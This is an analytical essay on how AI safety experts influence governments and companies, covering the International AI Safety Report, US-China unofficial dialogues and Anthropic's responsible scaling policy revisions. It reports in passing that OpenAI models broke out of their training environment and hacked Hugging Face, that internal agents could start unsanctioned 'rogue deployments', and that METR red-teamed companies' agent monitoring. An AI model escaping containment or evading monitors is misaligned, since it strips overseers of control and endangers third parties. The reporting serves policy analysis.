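Researchers in a field with imperfect methods can still tell governments what most of them believe and how sure they are. The International AI Safety Report is the most ambitious attempt at this. Governments at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit commissioned it, and Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the 2025 edition. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

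Bommasani considers it the best summary of the evidence available for AI policy, but he distinguishes summarising evidence from forming a consensus. The writers could report existing agreement but were not trying to create it. They also used work that had not been peer-reviewed, and judged sources by originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations. This is understandable in a field where research advances faster than journals can publish it, but it means readers have to trust the writers' judgement.

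Experts in the report broadly agree that the danger of releasing a model openly should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. They disagree about how large that risk is, but they share a test for judging it, as Haas's definition requires. Bommasani notes that the experts disagreed most about extreme risks, the subject that defines the AI safety community.

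He would like NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to build consensus. He says policymakers need it on thresholds and on the tests that companies run on their models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, but researchers have not agreed on what those are. He suggests that NeurIPS could start modestly, with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates and surveys at the conference.

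His model is the IPCC. Its scientists discuss a question, without voting, until they agree or establish that they can't. They express remaining uncertainty in standard phrases tied to numerical likelihoods. Governments review the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

The IPCC's method may suit AI safety less well than it suits climate science. Critics have long complained that seeking consensus favours the middle of the range, where scientists can agree on numbers, and plays down unlikely disasters. Bommasani acknowledges this. It is a serious drawback for people who worry mainly about an unlikely or uncertain disaster, and a consensus report might leave them with less influence than they have now.

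Independence is another difficulty. NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding, and people from the industry make up much of its attendance and some of its leadership. Bommasani thinks that conflict-of-interest rules like those for reviewing papers could manage this. That seems optimistic. A reviewer can withdraw from one paper, but if everyone with a financial interest in AI companies withdrew from a debate on regulating them, the debate would lose many of the best-informed people. The UN has since set up an independent scientific panel on AI, partly modelled on the IPCC. The panel's exact function was still unclear when Bommasani's paper appeared.

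The AI safety community as a whole falls somewhere between an epistemic community and what Haas would class as a lobby or movement. Some groups within it come closer to his definition of an epistemic community. Red-teamers, for example, have a test that everybody can recognise, which is whether an attack on a model works. The test has a limit, though. A successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attackers weren't good enough.

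If one respected researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent, a company can choose the estimate that suits its plans, much as the EU and the United States did with their experts on hormones. The company would find it harder to ignore a researcher who has just broken its own safeguard and can show its engineers how to do it again, so that kind of advice is more likely to change its decision.

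## 2019 to 2026: Unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts

A government that makes its AI companies slow down or add costly safeguards may fear that a rival country will overtake it. Some AI experts have therefore tried to influence the American and Chinese governments at the same time, through back channels like those Pugwash provided in the Cold War. Since 2024 the two governments have taken three steps that such experts favoured: a statement about who decides to use nuclear weapons, an agreement to hold official talks on AI, and a plan for a line to report AI incidents. The experts may well have made the first step easier, but the evidence that they caused the other two is weak.

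### The Brookings and Tsinghua talks

In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first round took place that October. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026. Two charitable bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue.

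The participants hold no government office, but several of the Americans used to. Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team by 2025, served as an undersecretary of defence under President Biden. Ryan Hass worked on Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit to Washington. R. David Edelman, now at MIT, is also a former official.

Several participants described their methods in the Brookings Institution's webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). For the first few years they published nothing, so people could speak freely. Early on, each team wrote memos on the ways AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks these memos were among its most useful results because they countered an argument for haste. If American officials believe that the Chinese don't know how unreliable military AI is, they may expect China to deploy it anyway and feel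 they have to do the same. A memo from Chinese experts listing the dangers weakens that belief, though only if Chinese generals listen to those experts.

The teams also played out imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios about an accident that either country could have caused, and when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The teams compiled a glossary that compared the two governments' definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems" without trying to merge them.

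By the spring of 2024 the teams had reached some agreement, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They agreed that weapons that use AI should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight, and that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The second channel, IDAIS, is mostly for scientists and deals more with AI in general than with weapons. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in October 2023. The non-profit Safe AI Forum has hosted later ones with partners in each country. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues.

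IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* contains most of the scientists' requests. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) describes the London meeting.

| Meeting | Main request or warning |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinate safety research and governance across countries |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
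| Venice, September 2024 | Agree on emergency preparedness; make developers demonstrate safety; fund research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require safety tests and monitoring; set "red lines" that outsiders can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cooperate against cyberattacks and biological misuse; groups with limited skills may acquire some state-level hacking methods within a year |

Fu Ying signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, so the two channels overlap. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing expressed enthusiasm, which is encouraging but did not commit them to anything.

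The requests seem to have moved towards subjects that governments find comfortable. The Beijing statement would have stopped companies in both countries from building certain systems, while the London one focused on criminals and terrorists, whom both governments already wanted to stop. This could be an early sign of co-optation, but the evidence had also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes as having unprecedented cyberattack capabilities. Its release would have given scientists good reason to worry about hackers even if they had never met an official.

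### The nuclear statement of 2024

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reported the same principle about seven months earlier. Kahl had served in Biden's administration and Fu Ying had been a senior diplomat, so the idea could easily have reached officials in both governments.

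Whether it did is less certain. Kahl said only that the participants were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, attributed the progress to the glossary. But he was judging a project he had funded, and none of the glossary's first six terms was specifically about nuclear weapons.

The governments also had other reasons to agree. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human in the loop, so the Americans were asking China to accept existing American policy. China had warned in 2021 that military AI could cause strategic miscalculation (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). And in May 2024, officials from the two countries had met in Geneva for their first talks on AI. Hass calls that meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. But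 Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, presents the nuclear statement as following from the Geneva talks. He describes unofficial dialogue as a supplementary channel, which is a smaller role than one might have expected him to claim for it.

The dialogue's most likely contribution was that Chinese experts who had examined the principle for years could assure their government that it was not a trap. Such assurance would have made agreement easier or quicker, but the two presidents might well have agreed without it, because hardly any leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war.

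The statement also leaves a lot unaddressed. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and recommends immediate retaliation, and a president with six minutes to decide accepts the recommendation. This would not break the agreement, because a human made the decision. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to go through the steps that lead to a launch, identify the risks at each, and find red lines that both can accept.

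### The agreement of May 2026

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. When President Trump visited Beijing that May, he and Xi agreed to resume them. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

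At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had already called for new official talks, and in February Fu Ying had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. About two weeks before the summit, the American researchers Kelly, Beall and Elmgren went to China to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, a trip they describe in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent's stated aim was closer to the London scientists' warning about hackers than to the three researchers' concern. But he and the London scientists may both have been reacting to Mythos, which alarmed people in Washington and Beijing.

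The timing also counts against a large role for the experts. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting throughout the two years when the governments did not talk, and IDAIS also met. If these unofficial talks had been enough to produce official ones, the official talks would probably have started before May 2026. A new model with obvious dangers and a summit at which the governments needed results explain the date better. The experts' preparation may still have helped officials decide what to discuss.

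### The incident line

Several incidents that summer gave the governments another reason to talk. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the attack. Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre and has taken part in its dialogue since the start. In the article, published on 3 September, she proposed that agencies in each country name emergency contact points for AI.

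On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a communication channel for such incidents and a further round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue".

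The experts had the idea first. Xiao had suggested a way to communicate about incidents in May, and the IDAIS scientists had asked for emergency agreements in 2024. It is much harder to show how the idea reached the officials who adopted it. The Americans proposed the hotline, but its most visible advocate worked in Beijing. The officials in charge came from trade and finance, and the Chinese commerce ministry described the New York meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Experts on military AI probably had better contacts in defence and foreign ministries. A hotline is also an obvious remedy, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, and officials could easily have thought of it themselves after that summer's break-ins.

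### How the Soviet case differs

The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue resembles the small study groups that grew out of Pugwash, with fairly consistent teams, dinners and several years of discretion. IDAIS is more like the big annual Pugwash conferences, with famous names and a public statement. Although the private contact has been regular, participants mostly report that they understand each other better, and seldom that anyone changed position. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, still doubted that current methods would lead to AI with general human abilities. Several of the Americans were more worried about that prospect. The Soviet physicists, by contrast, had come to accept an argument against missile defence that they first resisted. There is no sign that the Chinese experts ever opposed human control of nuclear weapons, so the Americans had less persuading to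 do and can claim less credit.

Decision-makers are more likely to listen to former ministers and undersecretaries, but in the United States that advantage depends on who is president. Kahl's service under Biden would have helped in 2024 and probably helped much less once Trump took office. Velikhov, by contrast, became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who then led the Soviet Union for six years.

Xi may be open to the experts' arguments. In July 2026 he called for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", a remark quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI was collecting evidence that China is willing to cooperate, so its selection is probably optimistic. Trump's position is less consistent. He wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and rejected calls to slow down, yet Bessent said in November that Trump had personally directed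 the new dialogue. Neither the talks nor the incident line needed a vote in Congress, so Trump's approval was enough, as Gorbachev's was for admitting foreign seismologists, but this also means that Trump or a successor could abandon them just as easily.

The largest difference from the Cold War is the role of companies. The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but Edelman observes in the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026) that no state has a monopoly on AI. Xiao calls the result an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI and governments have the power to make policy. IDAIS tries to narrow the gap by including company staff. The chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed those from Venice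 and Shanghai.

Their signatures did not bind their employers, so Bowman could state his own views but not commit Anthropic to them. The Venice statement, which Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, said developers must show that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, one of which concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos arguably crossed that line less than two years later.

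Company researchers also know secrets that their employers and governments want to protect. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, an issue brief on what unofficial meetings can safely discuss, warns that such meetings could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal how advanced a country's AI is. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China, argued that official talks would benefit the United States by helping it see, and even exploit, China's weaknesses. An expert who joins a dialogue to reduce a shared danger may therefore end up supplying intelligence to one side.

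It is unclear how tightly the Chinese state controls its participants. Soviet archives show that the Communist Party approved delegates to Pugwash, but no comparable records are open for these talks. Some Chinese partners are plainly official. A state technology centre helps organise a parallel dialogue on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving*. The Tsinghua scholars have a little more freedom than the Soviet comparison might suggest. In an essay in the June collection, Xiao asked Washington to change its mindset and asked nothing similar of Beijing, but in September she criticised both governments and wrote that Beijing had not set out a clear agenda. She also wrote that researchers should not have to fear that joining such talks will make later travel harder. Political pressure of this kind can reduce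 participation even when no one forbids the talks.

### Do the talks bind anyone?

Hass says he has met scepticism about unofficial dialogues both inside government and since leaving it. Edelman's modest defence is that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions, so outsiders can explore ideas for them while governments keep "total deniability" and take up whatever they like. This deniability makes it easier for a government to allow the talks, but it also means the government doesn't have to act on anything the experts agree on. Xiao admits that tension between the two countries limited what her dialogue achieved.

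The official steps aren't very binding either. Before the September summit, Dylan Welch wrote in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* that recent dealings between the two countries had yielded little but frustration. Lonergan notes that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and won't restrain either country's AI development. She would judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely to lead to conflict.

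An incident line could be worth having on those terms. If an American company's AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. A prompt warning with technical details might prevent retaliation. But a government that *had* ordered the attack could send the same message, so the line will work only if each side can check some of the other's claims or trusts the people who answer. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If officials ask them, experts who have spent years on crisis exercises could probably help most with these details.

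## 2023 to 2026: Outside safety researchers and AI companies' safety policies

AI companies make most of the decisions about which models to train and release, whatever the US and Chinese governments agree. Since 2023, a dozen of these companies have published safety policies. These policies are the clearest evidence of outside researchers' influence, because the researchers' proposals and many of the companies' revisions are public and dated. The researchers helped persuade companies to test for dangerous abilities and to say in advance what they would do about them. Anthropic also promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

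### Who had the idea

ARC Evals, a research group later renamed METR, developed the scheme behind these policies. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, supplied much of the thinking. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, helped present the scheme. They called it a responsible scaling policy. In the field, "scaling" means making AI systems more capable.

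The scheme is a set of conditional promises. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. A developer would test its models for this ability. If a model had it, the developer would have to make sure nobody could get such help from the model or steal its weights, the numbers that training produces. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would not let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would stop developing models with such abilities until it could.

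People who disagreed about the danger could all support this. Someone who feared a catastrophe would get a halt if the tests found a dangerous ability, and someone who thought the fear overblown could expect the tests to find nothing. But the approach works only if the tests give clear answers, and METR warned that the science behind them was very new. METR also expected that voluntary promises would not be enough. Some readers worried that it was offering them as a substitute for regulation, so in October 2023 it revised its post to say that it was not.

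Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the date on METR's post, but it drew on ARC Evals' work. Anthropic (2023) wrote in the policy that it had designed its commitments "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited the group with originating the framework. This is good evidence of influence, although a company that wants people to trust it also gains by naming an independent adviser. ARC Evals already knew the companies because it had tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before their release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

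### What Anthropic and OpenAI adopted

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American biosafety levels for dangerous germs. The precautions increase with the estimated risk, as they did under the Asilomar rules. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether a model could gather resources and survive without human help. ARC Evals advised on those tasks. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

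Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security that criminals were unlikely to defeat and that even governments could defeat only at significant expense. Before releasing one, it would have experts attack the model and would release it only if they found no risk of catastrophe. If its models improved faster than its precautions, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

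OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Stein-Perlman (*OpenAI*, 2023) considered it a responsible scaling policy under another name. Google DeepMind adopted a similar framework, and METR later counted twelve companies with one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The idea spread about as fast as METR wanted, since it had hoped for more than one reasonably strong policy within a few months.

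The researchers' role is harder to establish for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because politicians were also taking up the idea of responsible scaling. By late October 2023, a British minister and a Californian state senator had both spoken about it. The promises also required little immediate spending in 2023, since Anthropic thought no existing model was likely to need the expensive safeguards yet.

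### The level 3 safeguards

By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied its level 3 safeguards. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the company's safety policy required models that resist "jailbreaks", attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Many departments then had to cooperate. Engineers had to make the classifiers run cheaply, and other staff had to placate customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Partners that sold access to Claude also had to run the same protections. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant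 to jailbreaks without something like the policy.

This is the best evidence that outside researchers changed what an AI company did. They had the idea first, it reached the company by a documented route, and the company spent money and annoyed customers because of it. Karnofsky, the main witness, is not impartial, since he promoted such policies in 2023 and has worked at Anthropic since January 2025. But he openly doubts whether the safeguards were worth so much effort. Anthropic might have built weaker safeguards anyway, because no company wants its product to help in a chemical attack.

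Security went less well. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its level 3 security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor in its revision log. Karnofsky says some people had thought the standard covered even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Under METR's scheme, a company that ran out of time was supposed to wait, but Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it had to meet it.

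### The rewriting of February 2026

The next levels would have been much harder to reach. Anthropic had never fully defined them, but Karnofsky says people generally took them to require protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need this protection within two years. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet such a standard in time without pausing, perhaps for years, while competitors carried on.

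The tests also gave less clear results than METR's scheme required. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished.

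On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3, whose development Karnofsky had led. Williams and Freund examine the changes in detail in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The table compares the first policy and version 3 with the five things METR had asked for.

| METR's advice, 2023 | Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Anthropic's version 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits: name the abilities that present precautions can't handle | Defines level 3 and leaves higher levels for later | Keeps some thresholds, redefines or removes others |
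| Protections: name the safeguards those abilities require | Sets safeguards for level 3 | Keeps the level 3 safeguards, but only recommends stronger security to the whole industry |
| Evaluation: test often enough to get early warning | Requires tests every three months | Requires a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Response: be prepared to pause | Promises to pause | Drops the promise |
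| Accountability: let outsiders check and criticise | Requires the board to approve changes | Adds published safety goals, and outside review in limited cases |

Anthropic also changed how it compares risks. In 2023 it refused to judge its models against other companies' models, because a rival's dangerous product would not make its own acceptable. Since version 3 it has reported marginal as well as total risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 per cent without AI, 3 per cent after a rival releases a dangerous model, and 3.2 per cent after Anthropic releases a similar one. By the 2023 method, Anthropic's model adds about two percentage points, because it would have raised the risk from 1 to 3 per cent by itself. Compared with the risk after the rival's release, it adds only 0.2 points. If every company uses the second method, each can call its own contribution small.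 As a check, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

Anthropic made another change at an awkward time. One of its old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting them could have forced a pause. He thinks the company's judgements stayed reasonable, and treats the pressure as a reason to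 remove the penalty. That makes sense if nobody would ever have paused. A supporter of the original policy might answer that a penalty is supposed to create pressure, and that an outside judge should have decided whether it applied.

Dropping the pause was only partly a rejection of METR's advice. In 2023 METR had suggested that a company might carry on if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. Anthropic's first policy contained a much narrower exception, for an emergency such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic then dropped the pause.

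METR had also wanted companies to tell their staff, their boards and the government that their work was no longer safe if they used the exception. Under version 3, Anthropic would have to explain in a Risk Report how its models and safeguards compared with competitors' and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause as much alarm as a pause.

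They came to view version 3 more favourably. Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, and its new reports would also cover some models used only inside the company. They also thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to make a promise it would not keep, and they had never expected it to pause. Later revisions strengthened outside review a little. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still provides for external review.

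Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled accusing Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. The critic wrote that employees had replied, on more than a dozen occasions, that the scaling policy was the explicit commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he always expected to revise the policy. If the critic's memory is right, that commitment helped Anthropic answer people who might otherwise have opposed it more openly, without the company ever having to pause.

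### What evaluators give up for access

METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts a large amount of free use of their models and needs their permission to study unreleased ones. In return, it keeps their confidential information secret. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator could therefore learn of a danger and be unable to mention it in public.

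In February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

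The companies had no veto over this report, although METR had submitted some earlier reports for company approval. They could redact information about themselves, and could withdraw midway without an announcement. METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

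The right to leave silently is the most troubling of these terms. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst safeguards withdrew, readers would get a report on four fairly careful companies and not know that any were missing. METR disclosed the arrangement, so readers can allow for it, and it published an unwelcome conclusion anyway. A thoroughly co-opted evaluator would probably have done neither. But one reader rightly commented on the report that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

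METR also helps companies write the policies it later compares, which would make it awkward for METR to call one of them worthless. Its page *Published company policies* offers example drafts and advice, and says that listing a policy is not an endorsement.

Evaluations may still lead to changes. METR also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and described gaps in an October 2026 report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. That month, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have planned this anyway, and only its internal records could show whether METR's test prompted it. Earlier that year, according to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security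 systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had initiated the work, so company staff sometimes want outsiders to look for flaws in their employer's safeguards.

### The case that companies are absorbing their critics

Wilson, whose history accuses Cold War arms controllers of serving the weapons industry, suspects something similar is happening now. He told the Harvard Gazette that Silicon Valley may be supplying some of today's most influential "R&D elites". He called this a hunch and said it might take a future historian to uncover today's arrangements.

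Matias thinks that "safety" and "alignment" may now serve the purpose that "stability" served in the Cold War, because insiders who can define such words can steer public debate and government policy. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy offers some support for this view. Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations there without explaining why. It had been assessing such operations but had never made them a formal category of risk. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer considered them likely to be catastrophic. Two months after version 3, Anthropic released Mythos, which has powerful hacking abilities. However, the companies did not invent the focus on catastrophe, which outside researchers such as those at ARC Evals shared.

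Matias also suspects experts of dwelling on speculative dangers because officials then have to rely on experts to judge those dangers. This objection has weakened since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By his own argument, everyone in the debate has an interest in it, and he admits that his demand for independent evaluation is partly about money, since he wants evaluators to have stable jobs like those of people who check medicines and cars.

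The best systematic evidence on industry influence comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, and mentioned lobbying and other advocacy in 13 and influence through academics in 10. The interviewer had shown them a list of possible channels, which may have raised the counts. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence companies had.

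One interviewee thought that voluntary measures, including Anthropic's scaling policy, essentially set the agenda for regulation. METR had hoped governments would build on company policies in this way. Whether this is a success for the researchers or for the companies depends on what the laws require. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary practices would become a minimum for regulators to build on. He now finds that officials care a great deal about what companies can do without slowing down, and that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, because this would cost them little and burden their competitors.

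The same staffer compared arguing with companies about technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The military knows far more of them and can always produce new ones. The comparison fits disputes over whether a model has passed a threshold, since the company has most of the test results. An adviser can also lose influence this way, without being bribed or silenced, if he spends months debating how to measure an ability and never gets to ask whether the company should train the next model.

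Some researchers have also gone to work for the companies. Karnofsky is the most prominent example here, and one commenter on LessWrong was astonished that others had ignored his financial interest. His wife is one of Anthropic's founders, and the commenter expected the couple to become billionaires when the company went public. His financial interest makes outside scrutiny of his arguments more important, but it doesn't mean he is wrong about the tests or about competitors.

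The largest loss may be the other work the researchers could have done. Another critic in the discussion guessed that about 60 per cent of the safety community's talent and funding had gone into plans built on evaluations and conditional promises, when people could have campaigned for direct limits on AI development. A member of METR's staff replied that only two or three of its employees had previously held full-time jobs in technical safety research, though the critic recognised about half of the staff as long-standing members of the community. Karnofsky thinks a campaign for direct limits would have failed, because he saw almost no political support for limiting the size of training runs. If he is right, the companies gained little by drawing researchers away from it.

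### The case for working with the companies

Researchers who work with AI companies argue that outsiders can't see enough and would find out too late. A company may use a model internally before the public knows it exists, and the dangers that most worry the safety community could appear during that period. METR could not have judged the risk of rogue deployments from published information alone. Speed is just as important, because a company may replace a model before an outside laboratory can finish a careful study of it, as happened with Anthropic's biological trial.

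Insiders can also affect many small decisions that nobody would put in a law. At Anthropic, Karnofsky advised on questions such as which customers could be exempted from the classifiers, in meetings that an outside campaigner would not have attended. When staff proposed a change that would weaken a safeguard, someone often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update of its public report.

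Karnofsky argues more broadly that safety advocates should seek the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". If a rule is very burdensome and achieves little, staff will follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. This is sensible advice for choosing between safeguards, but it is much less convincing for deciding whether a company should build a dangerous model at all, because people inside the company will always see stopping as enormously damaging to the business. People who don't depend on the company's success are better placed to ask that question.

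DuPont's experience supports having both. McFarland helped to persuade its managers from inside, using evidence from a public review that the company did not control. His counterparts at AI companies rarely have such evidence. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* acknowledges that METR's work as an auditor depends partly on whether companies want to give it access. A legal right of access would remove much of this dependence and let outsiders see what insiders see. Wei and colleagues also recommend independent funding, and more technical expertise in government, which would help officials understand the auditors' findings.

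### How to tell influence from absorption

A company's thanks are weak evidence that an adviser influenced it. Dated records of decisions that went against the company's commercial interests would be much better evidence. If internal documents showed that Anthropic delayed a planned model release by two months after an evaluator's warning, the evaluator's influence would be hard to deny. But if they showed that Anthropic had already chosen the later date before the warning, the warning would have affected only what the company announced.

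Another test is whether companies keep their thresholds in place as models approach them. Anthropic's record is poor. It relaxed its security standard in May 2025 and removed the entry-level researcher threshold in February 2026, each time when the old wording was about to become hard to meet. It had reasons for both changes, which anyone can assess. But a company that learns from experience should sometimes find that a standard was too lenient, and tighten it when doing so is burdensome. A few such changes would make it much more believable that Anthropic is simply learning.

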